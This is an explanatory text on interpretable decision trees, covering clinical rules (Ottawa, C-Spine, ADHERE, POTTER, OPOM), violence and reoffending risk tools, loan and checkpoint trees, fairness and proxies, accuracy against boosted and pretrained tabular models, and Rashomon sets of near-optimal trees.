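The PECARN rules are easier to remember as a list than as a tree. A "yes" to any question removes a child from the low-risk group, so the order of the questions doesn't affect the result. Any tree in which one answer to each question always leads to the same label can become an "any of these" list. The heart-attack tree can't, because a patient older than 62.5 is at high risk only if their pulse is also fast.

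The Ottawa ankle rules are probably the most familiar example. A doctor orders an ankle X-ray if the patient has pain near the ankle bones and either tenderness at certain points on the bone or an inability to take four steps. Researchers derived the final rules by recursive partitioning, the usual medical name for learning a tree by repeated splitting. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* describes how they applied it to 20 candidate findings. In new patients, the refined rules caught all 50 fractures around the ankle bones and all 19 in the middle of the foot. The researchers estimated that the rules could reduce ankle X-rays by 34% and foot X-rays by 30%.

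A rule like this works only if two doctors would give the same answers. The Ottawa researchers measured agreement in 116 patients using kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For an earlier version of the rules, kappa was 0.56 for the ankle and 0.69 for the foot. This agreement is moderate to good, so some patients would have got an X-ray from one doctor but not from another using the same rule.

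*The Canadian C-Spine Rule for Radiography in Alert and Stable Trauma Patients* used kappa, logistic regression and recursive partitioning to build a rule for when to X-ray the neck. Doctors at ten Canadian emergency departments recorded 20 findings for 8,924 adults before any X-ray, and 151 of the patients (1.7%) had an important injury. The resulting rule has the shape of a tree. The doctor checks, in order, whether a danger sign such as age 65 or over makes an X-ray necessary, whether a reassuring sign makes it safe to test the neck's movement, and whether the patient can turn the neck 45 degrees each way.

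Researchers developed the Canadian CT Head Rule, for adults with minor head injuries, using logistic regression followed by recursive partitioning. The rule has seven variables, and doctors scanned 67% of the 3,121 patients enrolled in the study, according to Core EM's *Canadian Head CT Decision Tool*.

Printing a decision tree as a list leaves out the leaf probabilities, so a doctor sees that a patient needs an X-ray but not whether the chance of a fracture is 5% or 50%.

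### Sorting patients into risk groups

Unlike emergency rules, which end in an action, some trees end only in a level of risk, and doctors decide what to do about it. Fonarow and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Acutely Decompensated Heart Failure*, built one from ADHERE, a US registry of patients hospitalized because their heart failure had suddenly worsened. They applied the CART method to 39 variables from about 33,000 hospital stays. The tree uses three measurements from the day of admission: blood urea nitrogen (which rises when the kidneys are failing), systolic blood pressure, and creatinine.

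| Blood urea nitrogen | Systolic blood pressure | Creatinine | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 43 mg/dL | 115 or above | Not used | 2.1% |
| Below 43 mg/dL | Below 115 | Not used | 5.5% |
| 43 mg/dL or above | 115 or above | Not used | 6.4% |
| 43 mg/dL or above | Below 115 | Below 2.75 mg/dL | 12.4% |
| 43 mg/dL or above | Below 115 | 2.75 mg/dL or above | 21.9% |

The tree separated patients similarly well in about 32,000 later stays from the same registry, though this did not test it in a different set of hospitals. A regression model from the same data ranked patients somewhat better, but a doctor would need a calculator to use it. The 2013 US guideline on heart failure listed the tree among the established risk scores.

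As with the pneumonia model, the deaths occurred among patients receiving the usual hospital care, so the 2.1% group is known to be at low risk only when treated in hospital.

Cancer specialists have used the same method since the 1990s and call the resulting groups "RPA classes", for recursive partitioning analysis. Gaspar and colleagues (1997) applied it to 1,200 patients from three radiotherapy trials whose cancer had spread to the brain. The tree first split patients by Karnofsky score, which rates from 0 to 100 how well a person manages daily life. Patients who scored below 70 formed class III and lived for a median of 2.3 months. Class I patients scored at least 70, were under 65, had their original cancer under control and had no spread outside the brain. They lived for a median of 7.1 months. Everyone else was in class II and lived for a median of 4.2 months.

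Class II joins several leaves because the patients in them survived for similar lengths of time, so it mixes 50-year-olds whose original cancer is growing with 70-year-olds whose cancer is under control. This matters little when researchers use such classes to balance the groups in a trial, which is their main use in research. It matters more when a doctor quotes the median survival to one patient. The survival times also reflect the treatments available at the time.

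### Optimal trees for surgery and liver transplants

The group that developed OCT also built POTTER (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk). In *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear*, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2018) trained POTTER's trees on about 383,000 emergency operations recorded in a US surgical registry from 2007 to 2013. Separate trees predict death, any complication and 18 specific complications. Surgeons can use these predictions when deciding whether to operate on a very sick patient and what to tell the family beforehand.

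The researchers tested POTTER on the registry's 2014 operations. Its AUC for predicting death was 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the registry's own risk calculator, 0.89 for a points score for emergency surgery, and 0.87 for the anesthesiologists' standard rating of a patient's fitness. The gain over the best alternative is small, and it was measured on later patients in the same registry.

Surgeons use POTTER through a phone app that asks one question at a time, with each answer determining the next question. After 4 to 11 questions, it gives the risk of death. A surgeon can follow a single patient's route through the tree and change an answer to see how the risk changes. But the app doesn't show the whole tree, so its users can't check it for strange branches, as the physicians did with the diabetes tree. Researchers have since compared POTTER's estimates with those of surgeons.

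Bertsimas, Kung and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of tree to rank candidates for donated livers. The US ranks them by MELD, a score from a few blood tests that reflects how soon a person is likely to die without a transplant. The new model, OPOM (optimized prediction of mortality), predicts whether a candidate will die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. Its AUC was higher than MELD's at every level of disease severity.

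The researchers then ran both systems through a simulator that US transplant authorities use to compare allocation policies. Ranking patients by OPOM led to about 418 fewer simulated deaths a year. OPOM has not been used to allocate livers to real patients, so this figure depends on the simulator's assumptions, including how often surgeons accept offered organs. Hospitals might also behave differently once they knew which measurements moved a patient up the list. When the US revised its formula in 2023, it chose MELD 3.0, an update of the existing score.

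### Trees for choosing a treatment

A treatment does not necessarily help patients at high risk. Suppose 40% of one group die with or without a drug, while in another group the drug cuts deaths from 10% to 5%. A tree that predicts death would identify the first group, but only the second benefits from the drug. To find the second group, a program must split patients by the drug's effect, which nobody can observe in one person because each person either took the drug or did not.

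A randomized trial solves this by creating two comparable groups. Within any leaf, the patients who got the drug and those who did not differ only by chance, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit*, use trial data in this way:

1. Their program grows many forests. It gives each possible split a score that depends half on how well the split separates patients with good and bad outcomes, and half on how much the drug's effect differs between the two sides.
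2. It counts how often each pair of patients lands in the same leaf, and treats pairs that often do so as similar.
3. It sorts similar patients into clusters.
4. It trains one small decision tree to predict each patient's cluster from characteristics such as age. This is the only tree that a doctor needs to read.
5. It tests whether the drug's effect differs between the leaves of that tree.

The last step needs a strict standard because a program that searches many subgroups will find some that look special by chance. With 20 independent subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Li and colleagues therefore shuffled the treatment labels 1,000 times to see how strong a pattern chance alone could produce. They found that a p-value had to be below 0.006, not 0.05, to keep false discoveries at 5%. They acknowledge that shuffling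 the labels also erases any benefit that all patients share, so the comparison is not quite right.

Li and colleagues applied the method to 822 patients with advanced bowel cancer in a trial that added the drug panitumumab to chemotherapy. The tree identified patients whose tumors had no KRAS gene mutation as the ones who benefited, in that their cancer took longer to grow. Doctors already knew this, and regulators restrict the drug to such patients. The result is a useful but easy check on the method, because the program had only three characteristics to choose from (KRAS status, age and physical fitness). Li and colleagues say that the profiles need independent validation before anyone uses them to allocate treatment.

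Their simulations show that the method's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the trial and of the effect. In one set, a quarter of the patients truly benefited. With 1,000 patients and a drug that halved the rate of events in that quarter, the method found roughly 90% of them, and 77% of the patients it selected truly benefited. With 500 patients and a 30% reduction, which is closer to many real trials, it found 56%, and only 40% of those it selected truly benefited.

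Hospital records contain far more patients than trials do, but doctors chose who got each treatment. Suppose a drug has no effect. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severely ill patients, 40% of whom die, and to 20 of 100 mildly ill patients, 10% of whom die. Of the 100 treated patients, 34 die, compared with 16 of the 100 untreated ones, so the drug seems to double the death rate. A tree that first splits on severity will correctly find no effect in either branch, but it can do this only if someone recorded the severity. However many records there are, they can't show whether doctors also had unrecorded reasons for their choices, so anyone who learns a treatment tree from them has to assume that doctors had none.

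Some trees with treatments in their leaves show what doctors tend to do, not which treatment would benefit the patient. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) learn trees of this kind. For example, they use the records of 4,222 intensive care patients to imitate how doctors prescribe antibiotics, based on eight measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count. Such a tree can show how practice varies between hospitals, but a doctor who followed it as advice would copy other doctors' habits, including their mistakes.

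A tree can also show what a computer system recommends. Lamy, Ellini and colleagues (2013), in *Use of the C4.5 machine learning algorithm*, checked software that compares prescriptions for type 2 diabetes with the French guideline. They ran it on 147,680 combinations of inputs, almost every one possible, and trained an unpruned tree on the results. Unlike most surrogate trees, this one matched the software on every case it was trained on. The final version had 60 nodes. Two physicians compared it with the guideline and found no missing recommendation, and when the researchers deliberately deleted rules from the software, the experts spotted the gaps in the tree. The method becomes difficult for conditions such as high blood pressure, where the guideline uses too many variables to try every combination.

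## Where have trees been used outside medicine?

Researchers have also built decision trees to help courts, lenders, soldiers and employment offices sort people. Most of these trees have not gone beyond research. The main exception is a tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients, which is sold to clinicians, but the version on sale is no longer a single tree that a person can read.

### Violence by discharged psychiatric patients

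Clinicians may have to judge whether a psychiatric patient will attack someone after discharge. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed 939 patients aged 18 to 40 from hospitals at three US sites for 20 weeks after discharge. Researchers interviewed the patients and people who knew them, and checked arrest and hospital records. They counted injuries to others, sexual assaults, and attacks or threats with a weapon as violence, and found that 176 patients (18.7%) had been violent.

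Henry Steadman, John Monahan and colleagues described their first tree for assessing violence risk in *A classification tree approach* (2000). It drew on 134 possible risk factors, and the most useful was a psychopathy checklist that takes a trained clinician more than an hour to complete. In *Developing a clinically useful actuarial tool for assessing violence risk* (2000), Monahan, Steadman and colleagues therefore removed 28 factors that are hard to obtain in a clinic and built a new tree from the other 106. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the first.

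The new tree first splits patients by how serious their past arrests were. If a patient has been arrested for a violent crime, the clinician asks about recent fantasies of violence. Patients who report them fall in a leaf where 53% were violent. Patients who deny them are split by whether they have a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and those who do fall in a leaf where only 7% were violent. This split compares patients with schizophrenia to other psychiatric patients, including those with personality disorders.

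The program labels a leaf low risk if fewer than 9% of its patients were violent (half the average rate) and high risk if more than 37% were (twice the average). It pools the patients from all the leaves in between and grows another tree for them. After three rounds, it had labeled 478 patients low risk, of whom 5% were violent, and 204 high risk, of whom 45% were violent. It left the other 257 unclassified.

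Leaving 27% of patients without a label is more honest than forcing everyone into one of two groups. But the repeated rounds make the tree harder to follow, because a patient labeled in the third round has already passed through two other trees. Monahan and colleagues admitted that the result might seem too complicated for clinical practice and planned software to guide clinicians through it.

### From one tree to ten

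The software became a commercial product called the Classification of Violence Risk, or COVR. Its developers explain in *The Classification of Violence Risk* (2006) that the first questions in a tree have the most influence on a patient's classification, so they built ten trees, each starting with a different question. *The Lack of Cross-Validation Can Lead to Inflated Results and Spurious Conclusions* (Bokhari and Hubert, 2018) gives another reason for combining trees. The predictions of the two earlier trees had a correlation of only 0.52, although both trees came from the same patients and were about equally accurate.

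Each tree contributes 1 for high risk, −1 for low risk or 0 for anything else, and the total places the patient in one of five groups. The developers found that five trees were enough. If three trees classify a patient as high risk, one as low risk and one as neither, his total is 2, which puts him in a group with an estimated 56% risk of violence. If one of the three high-risk results had been a 0 instead, his total would have been 1 and his estimated risk 26%.

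The clinician cannot see this from the report, which gives the estimate, its margin of error and a list of the factors used. COVR can draw on 40 risk factors, and its developers say the combined trees are unsuited to paper and pencil. A clinician who disagrees with the estimate cannot trace how it was reached. Combining trees does have a practical advantage. COVR can leave out an answer that the clinician does not believe, as long as at least five of the ten trees are complete, whereas a single tree would stop at the first missing answer.

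The gain in accuracy was smaller than it first seemed. On the patients used to build it, the combined model had an AUC of 0.88. The developers then tested COVR on new patients:

| Group | Expected to be violent | Violent, strict definition | Violent, broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| High risk | 64% | 35% | 49% |

*Assessing Risk of Future Violence Among Forensic Psychiatric Inpatients* reports an AUC in this test of 0.63 with the strict definition and 0.70 with the broader one. COVR still separated the two groups, but taking "64%" literally would have badly misled a clinician.

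Bokhari and Hubert blame the lack of cross-validation, which the developers had rejected because it "wastes information". To show the danger, they grew a tree on the same study's data and allowed leaves with a single patient. The tree misclassified only 8 of the 939 patients it was built on, but about 30% of patients in cross-validation, whereas predicting that nobody would be violent is wrong for only 19%. Bokhari and Hubert also point out that the 37% cutoff implies that missing a violent patient is about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly labeling a peaceful one violent. Monahan and colleagues had offered the cutoff as an illustration and said the choice must depend on legal or policy values.

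The developers recommend that a clinician review every COVR estimate. They also warn that patients may be less truthful when their answers affect their care. Patients in the study had been promised confidentiality, which an ordinary hospital cannot offer.

### Reoffending: a short list against COMPAS

Rudin and her co-authors asked whether a few readable rules could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, with its more than 130 inputs. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built a program called CORELS that learns rule lists, which are decision trees with one long branch. Using records that ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list for predicting reoffending within two years:

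1. Is the person a man aged 18 to 20? If so, predict that he will reoffend.
2. If not, is the person aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offenses? If so, predict reoffending.
3. If not, does the person have more than three prior offenses? If so, predict reoffending; if not, predict none.

Like the programs for optimal trees, CORELS uses bounds to discard candidate lists. When it finishes, it can certify that no list made from its fixed set of possible rules scores better on the training data. In tests by Angelino and colleagues, it generally found the best list within seconds and certified it within about ten minutes.

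The list and COMPAS were each right in about two thirds of cases. This is strong evidence that courts don't need a secret formula to reach that level of accuracy, but much weaker evidence for using the list, which would be wrong about one person in three. The list remains a research result, and Angelino and colleagues say that their models cannot be used for policy-making. The models describe correlations, not causes, and they ignore the different consequences of the two kinds of mistake and the cost of gathering information.

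It also contains oddities that a reader can find quickly. It predicts that a 22-year-old woman with two prior offenses will reoffend, but that a 19-year-old woman with three will not. Few judges would defend that difference. It probably arises because the program had to cover many people with few rules, and women under 21 with several prior offenses were too rare to justify their own rule.

### Short-term loans

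Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, built a fast-and-frugal tree for approving or rejecting loans. They used 4,445 short-term loans to new customers of a UK lender, 29% of whom defaulted. The first question is whether the applicant has been in the same job for at least five years. If so, the lender approves the loan. Of the 404 such applicants in the test data, 50 (12%) defaulted. The other four questions are about past defaults, fixed employment, savings and home ownership.

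Gadzinski and Castello then trained ten neural networks on the same five variables and plotted how each variable affected the predicted risk. The plots suggested that having a fixed job mattered less than the tree implied, so they swapped the positions of the questions about employment and home ownership. They also added two questions that combine variables. The final model is still a short tree, and they used the black-box networks only to improve its design.

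They tested the models on 100 different divisions of the data. The original tree was right in 72.6% of cases, the revised one in 76.6% and logistic regression in 79.1%. Approving every loan would have been right in 71%, so overall accuracy says little here. The table converts their results into outcomes for 1,000 applicants, of whom 710 would repay and 290 would default:

| | Good loans approved | Defaults avoided |
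|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 710 | 0 |
| Original tree | 540 | 184 |
| Revised tree | 640 | 122 |
| Logistic regression | 650 | 136 |

The revised tree is more accurate because it approves more people, but it avoids far fewer defaults. Compared with logistic regression, the original tree avoids 48 more defaults but turns away 110 more good customers. It is the better choice only if a default costs the lender more than about 2.3 times as much as refusing a good customer. This comparison overstates the case for the tree, because a lender could also make logistic regression stricter by changing its cutoff.

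The data include only loans the lender granted. Nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the tree's performance on all applicants is unknown. The lender promised to try the method on real cases and share the results, but the published evidence comes entirely from past loans.

### Vehicles at a checkpoint

Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, applied the same type of tree to military stability operations, where soldiers at a checkpoint must decide whether an approaching vehicle is a threat. They class such trees as psychological heuristics, which are rules that rely on basic abilities such as recognizing a pattern, can ignore some of the information, and are easy to apply and explain. These qualities matter to a soldier who has seconds to decide and cannot consult a computer.

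Keller and Katsikopoulos tested their tree on records of past incidents, not at a working checkpoint. Such records can show how a tree would have classified the vehicles involved, but they may leave out the many vehicles that passed without trouble. This omission matters because attacks are rare. If one vehicle in 10,000 carried an attacker, a tree that caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 1% of civilians would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack. A simple tree is also risky here because attackers who learn its questions can prepare for them.

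### Seeing a proxy

A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, such as race or poverty, because the two are correlated. An outsider can look for proxies in a tree by reading its questions. The loan tree favors people who own a home, which is partly a measure of wealth. Its first question favors older applicants, since hardly any 20-year-olds have spent five years in one job. The MacArthur tree's questions include whether the patient had paid work and whether the patient's father used drugs excessively, which may reflect a poor childhood as much as anything about the patient.

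Race was one of the 106 candidate factors for the MacArthur tree, but it is not among the factors that Monahan and colleagues define for the finished version. Readers can check this in the publication, whereas journalists had to guess at the role of race in COMPAS from its scores.

Reading a tree's questions does not show how strongly they act as proxies for sensitive traits such as sex. An auditor needs data on the people the tree sorts to measure that. Removing the sensitive variables is not enough to make the tree's decisions independent of them. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used Swiss records to build trees that assign unemployed people to training courses. They measured the link between the assignments and people's sex and nationality on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The link was 0.459 when the tree could use sex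 and nationality, and still 0.266 when it could use only age, past earnings and whether someone had a degree.

### A readable leaf that treats two groups differently

A tree can be unfair even if none of its questions looks suspicious. Suppose a leaf gives the same predicted risk to everyone with more than three prior offenses. Police patrol group A's neighborhoods more heavily, so its members get long records for conduct that often goes unrecorded elsewhere. Their true risk of reoffending is therefore lower than that of group B members with the same record.

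| | Group A | Group B | Whole leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Will reoffend | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| True risk | 30% | 65% | 53% |
| Wrongly labeled "high risk" | 70 | 70 | 140 |

More than half of the 300 people in the leaf will reoffend, so the tree labels them all "high risk". The label is wrong for 70% of group A and 35% of group B. Everyone can read the tree's question, and it is the same for both groups, but the difference in error rates can be found only by checking the outcomes for each group.

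A penalty on each leaf can stop the program from splitting this one. Even a question that separated the two groups perfectly would reduce the errors only from 140 to 100, by labeling group A "low risk". If the training data covered 10,000 people and the penalty were 0.005 per leaf, a new leaf would have to remove more than 50 errors, so the program would not add the question. The smaller a group is, the less likely the program is to add a question that helps only its members.

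Checking outcomes by group can fail too, because real records usually show rearrests rather than reoffending. If heavier policing also leads to more repeat arrests in group A, its recorded risk could rise to 65%, and the audit would show no difference between the groups.

### A fair tree for training courses

Bearth and colleagues also propose a way to weaken proxies while keeping the tree readable. They tested it on 64,262 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. The aim was to choose the course that would give each person the most months in work over the following 31 months. The method has four steps:

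1. A black-box model estimates how many months each person would work after each course.
2. The program replaces each person's age, earnings and degree status with a rank within their own group, such as foreign women or Swiss men.
3. It searches for the best tree of depth three, using the ranks.
4. It converts the cutoffs back into ordinary units, separately for each group.

For example, a cutoff at the 40th percentile of earnings might mean 25,000 francs for foreign women and 45,000 for Swiss men. This gives four small trees, one for each combination of sex and nationality, with the same questions but different cutoffs. People cannot be ranked finely on a yes-or-no variable such as having a degree, so the program sometimes sends a fixed share of those with the same answer down each branch at random.

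The cost appears in months of work, not in accuracy, because the tree chooses a course instead of predicting an outcome:

| Rule | Average months in work | Link with sex and nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that can use sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Fair tree | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Black box | 18.17 | 0.097 |

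The fair tree loses less than one day of work per person compared with the tree that can use sex and nationality, and almost nothing compared with the tree that cannot. The fourth row shows why the loss is so small. Sending everyone to a computer course treats people equally and works nearly as well, so a tree had little to gain from treating them differently. Where people need very different things, equal treatment could lead to a much larger loss.

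The averages also hide differences between individuals. Compared with the tree that ignored sex and nationality, the fair tree gave 577 of the roughly 11,900 people in the test a worse expected result and 595 a better one. Both groups were older and had earned less than the rest. The fair tree is also open to a new objection because it splits on sex and nationality first. A Swiss man and a foreign woman of the same age, with the same earnings and qualifications, can get different courses, and both can see from the tree that sex or nationality is the reason.

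Bearth and colleagues call a rule fair if it gives each course to the same share of every group. They note that this makes no sense for some courses, such as lessons in the local language for native speakers. This definition would not help in the reoffending example either, because everyone in that leaf already gets the same label, whichever group they belong to.

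## How much accuracy does a single tree give up?

In most comparisons, a single decision tree predicts less accurately than a forest, a boosted model or a well-built regression model. The loss in accuracy varies widely between datasets, and much of it comes from how a tree handles measurements such as age and blood pressure.

### What a cut-off throws away

Suppose the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack doubles with every ten years of age, from 3% at 50 to 6% at 60, 12% at 70 and 24% at 80. A tree with three leaves splits patients at ages 60 and 75 and assigns each patient the average risk in their leaf. With equal numbers of patients at every age from 45 to 85, the three averages are 3.7%, 10.6% and 24.5%.

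| Age | True risk | Tree's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 61 | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| 74 | 15.8% | 10.6% |
| 76 | 18.2% | 24.5% |

The patients aged 59 and 61 have almost the same true risk, but the tree's estimates for them differ by 7 percentage points. Its estimates for the patients aged 61 and 74 are the same, although the 74-year-old is about two and a half times as likely to die. A hospital that used the tree to offer a treatment to everyone with a risk above 15% would wrongly exclude the 74-year-old.

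More questions would let the tree follow the curve more closely, but each one leaves fewer patients for the next. If each question divides its group in half, a tree built on 9,298 patients has about 1,160 in a leaf after three questions and 145 after six. About 1,010 of the 9,298 patients died. At that rate, a leaf of 145 would include only about 16 deaths, so its estimated risk of 11% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

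Logistic regression, which estimates a risk by adding up weighted variables, uses all 9,298 patients to estimate the effect of age. In its basic form, it assumes that age affects everyone's risk in the same way. A tree doesn't assume this, so it can do better when one variable changes the effect of another, as with the drug that helps only carriers of a gene variant.

### Heart attacks and heart failure in Ontario

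Austin (2006), in *A comparison of regression trees, logistic regression, generalized additive models*, compared trees with logistic regression using the records of 9,484 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with a heart attack. He randomly split the patients into one group for building models and another for testing them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The trees had an average AUC of 0.762, compared with 0.845 for a simple logistic regression model.

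A larger study, *Regression trees for predicting mortality in patients with cardiovascular disease* (2012), also included forests and boosted models. Austin, Lee and colleagues built every model on patients from 1999 to 2001 and tested it on patients from 2004 and 2005. The table shows the AUC for predicting death within 30 days among the later patients.

| Model | Heart attack | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
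| Single tree | 0.767 | 0.661 |
| Random forest | 0.843 | 0.764 |
| Boosted trees | 0.852 | 0.777 |
| Logistic regression | 0.852 | 0.781 |
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.858 | 0.786 |
| Existing risk score | 0.826 | 0.775 |

The version "with curves" allows the effect of a measurement such as age to follow a curve rather than a straight line. Given one heart-attack patient who died and one who survived, this model ranked the pair wrongly about 14% of the time, compared with about 23% for the tree.

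The heart-attack tree lost information. It had eight leaves, so it could give only eight different risks, from 4.0% to 54.6%, while the risks from logistic regression ran from 0.1% to 96.4%. Austin and colleagues also took a typical patient and varied one measurement at a time. The tree's prediction changed only once as age rose, and it did not change with blood pressure, heart rate, glucose or creatinine. The tree either never used these variables or used them only on branches that this patient did not reach.

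The tree performed worse than even the GRACE score, which combines age, blood pressure, heart rate, creatinine and a grade for signs of heart failure. Having few inputs therefore doesn't explain the tree's weaker performance.

The programs that competed with the trees in these results are out of date, because stronger ones have appeared since 2012. The trees are less dated, because many researchers still grow trees greedily and prune them by cross-validation. Optimal trees would probably recover part of the lost accuracy, but they also assign a single risk to each leaf, so their predictions still change in steps.

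### Single trees against the strongest models of 2026

Many of the leading models for tables of data are now pretrained tabular models, also called tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones, before they receive any real patient data. The user supplies past cases with known outcomes and a row for the new patient. The best-known model, TabPFN, then predicts the outcome in one pass without further training, using a calculation that nobody could follow by hand.

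The main TabPFN paper, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2025 and covered 57 datasets with at most 10,000 rows each. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026, the top ten methods on TabArena, a public ranking based on 51 datasets, were all pretrained tabular models or automated systems that tune and combine models, with no single tree among them. The lead changes quickly, and in November Amazon's Mitra-v2 took first place among single models (Kong, 2026, *Mitra-v2*).

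A general ranking may not apply to medicine, so Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, tested models on 94 biomedical datasets, from hospital records to gene activity. Of the 21 models that could handle every dataset, the single tree had the worst average rank:

| Model | Average rank (1 is best) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 8.0 | 0.84 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 9.1 | 0.82 |
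| Ridge regression (a weighted sum) | 11.2 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 11.6 | 0.78 |
| Single tree | 18.8 | 0.28 |

The score is 1 for the best model on a dataset and 0 for the worst, so it shows where the tree falls between them but not how large the gap is. If the 21 models had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.82 on a dataset, a tree at 0.80 would score 0. The tree ranked first on at least one dataset. Many of the other datasets are also very unlike a bedside decision, since 36 of the 94 have more than 2,000 variables. A small tree can use only a handful of those variables, while a weighted sum can use them all.

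Pretrained models do not always lead on clinical data. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with twelve established model types on twelve tasks, such as predicting survival with colorectal cancer. The best established model was a boosted one in eleven tasks and a random forest in the twelfth, so the single tree was never the best. TabPFN beat the best established model in two tasks and lost to it in ten, but most of the gaps in AUC were no more than 0.02.

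A newer version, TabPFN-3, gave similarly mixed results in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026). On two collections of intensive care records, MIMIC and eICU, it scored 0.792 and 0.759, while the boosted-tree program XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on smaller datasets about diabetes and heart disease, by margins that could be due to chance.

The strongest models can also give poor risk estimates. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues report that on a task using X-chromosome data, TabPFN 2.5 ranked cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, but its predicted probabilities were wrong by about 26 percentage points on average. A simple weighted sum had an AUC of 0.995, and its probabilities were wrong by about half a percentage point. The researchers applied none of the standard corrections for this problem, so a hospital could probably reduce the error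 by using them.

### Do simple models match complex ones?

Rudin's case against black boxes relies on simple models being about as accurate as complex ones when the variables are meaningful. In *Open your black box classifier*, Lisboa (2023) makes the stronger claim that an interpretable model can represent, without loss of performance, any black box that predicts probabilities from tabular data.

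The Ontario results support the milder claim, because logistic regression did as well as forests and boosted trees for both conditions. In the biomedical comparison, the differences among the ten models with the best average ranks were not statistically significant, and ridge regression ranked slightly above the random forest. But all ten were black boxes, and in each of the twelve clinical tasks at least one boosted model or forest beat logistic regression. The evidence suggests that a good simple model often comes close to the accuracy of more complex models but does not always match it.

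None of this shows that a small tree can serve as the simple model. In Ontario the tree scored 0.09 lower than logistic regression for heart attacks and 0.12 lower for heart failure. People who choose a tree because "simple models are just as accurate" may be relying on evidence about regression.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares trees limited to a depth of six with other readable models on 216 datasets. On the 137 datasets with a numeric outcome, trees were in the weaker group. The most accurate models were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each variable and sometimes for pairs of variables, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the differences were much smaller. Explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead, naive Bayes (a simple probability method) was clearly behind, and the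 rest, including trees, had overlapping results.

Greedy trees were only slightly more accurate than optimal trees from GOSDT. The optimal trees had far fewer nodes but took about 100 times as long to train. The study included no black-box models, so it measures how much accuracy a tree gives up only relative to other readable models.

A single tree may lose little accuracy on yes-or-no predictions, but the Ontario studies show that it can lose a lot when the risk depends smoothly on many measurements. A developer can find out which situation applies by fitting a logistic regression model and a boosted model to the same data, which takes minutes.

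A single tree loses accuracy because it has to be small enough for a person to read. A tree of unlimited size could copy a complex model exactly, but copying a boosted model that adds up points from 15 yes-or-no questions can take 2^15 = 32,768 leaves. A program can remove any branch where the remaining questions cannot change the label, but the tree may still be too large to read.

### Many trees that are almost as good

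Many different trees usually predict almost as well as the best one on a given dataset. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of one type whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

For example, the best tree for 1,000 patients might have five leaves and 125 errors. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, its score is 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.150. With a tolerance of 5%, the set includes every tree that scores 0.1575 or less. A tree with three leaves and 142 errors scores 0.142 + 0.015 = 0.157, so it is in the set. A hospital might prefer it because it is smaller, or choose another tree from the set because it avoids a slow blood test or makes similar errors for men and women.

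Listing the whole set is hard because it can be enormous. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that the set may contain more than a trillion trees with only ten variables and a depth of four. TreeFARMS, the first program to list the set for small trees, returns every tree within the tolerance but in no particular order. The user has to guess a good tolerance in advance. If the tolerance is too generous, the program may produce billions of trees, and if it runs out of time, it may miss the best ones.

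SORTD, the program by Arslan and colleagues, lists the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any point and keep the best ones found so far. It starts by finding the optimal tree through dynamic programming, and then builds the next-best trees by combining subtrees:

1. Suppose a question divides the patients into two groups. The best subtree for the left group adds 0.10 to the score and the second best adds 0.40. For the right group, the figures are 0.10 and 0.32.
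2. The best tree that starts with this question combines the two best subtrees and scores 0.20.
3. The next one must replace one of the two subtrees with the second best. Replacing the right one gives 0.42, and replacing the left one gives 0.50.
4. The program outputs the tree that scores 0.42 and keeps the other in a queue. It then adds the combinations that follow from the tree it has just used.

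It repeats this for every possible starting question and always outputs the lowest score available. It avoids most of the work by computing a third-best or fourth-best subtree only when needed.

The program saves more time on the last two levels of a tree by using one count for each variable and each pair of variables. It can then score every tree of depth two by subtraction, without going through the records again. For example, if 25 of the patients who died had low blood pressure, and 10 of those also had a fast pulse, then 15 had low blood pressure without a fast pulse. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. GRAVITree, from 2026, takes a similar approach to listing the near-best falling trees.

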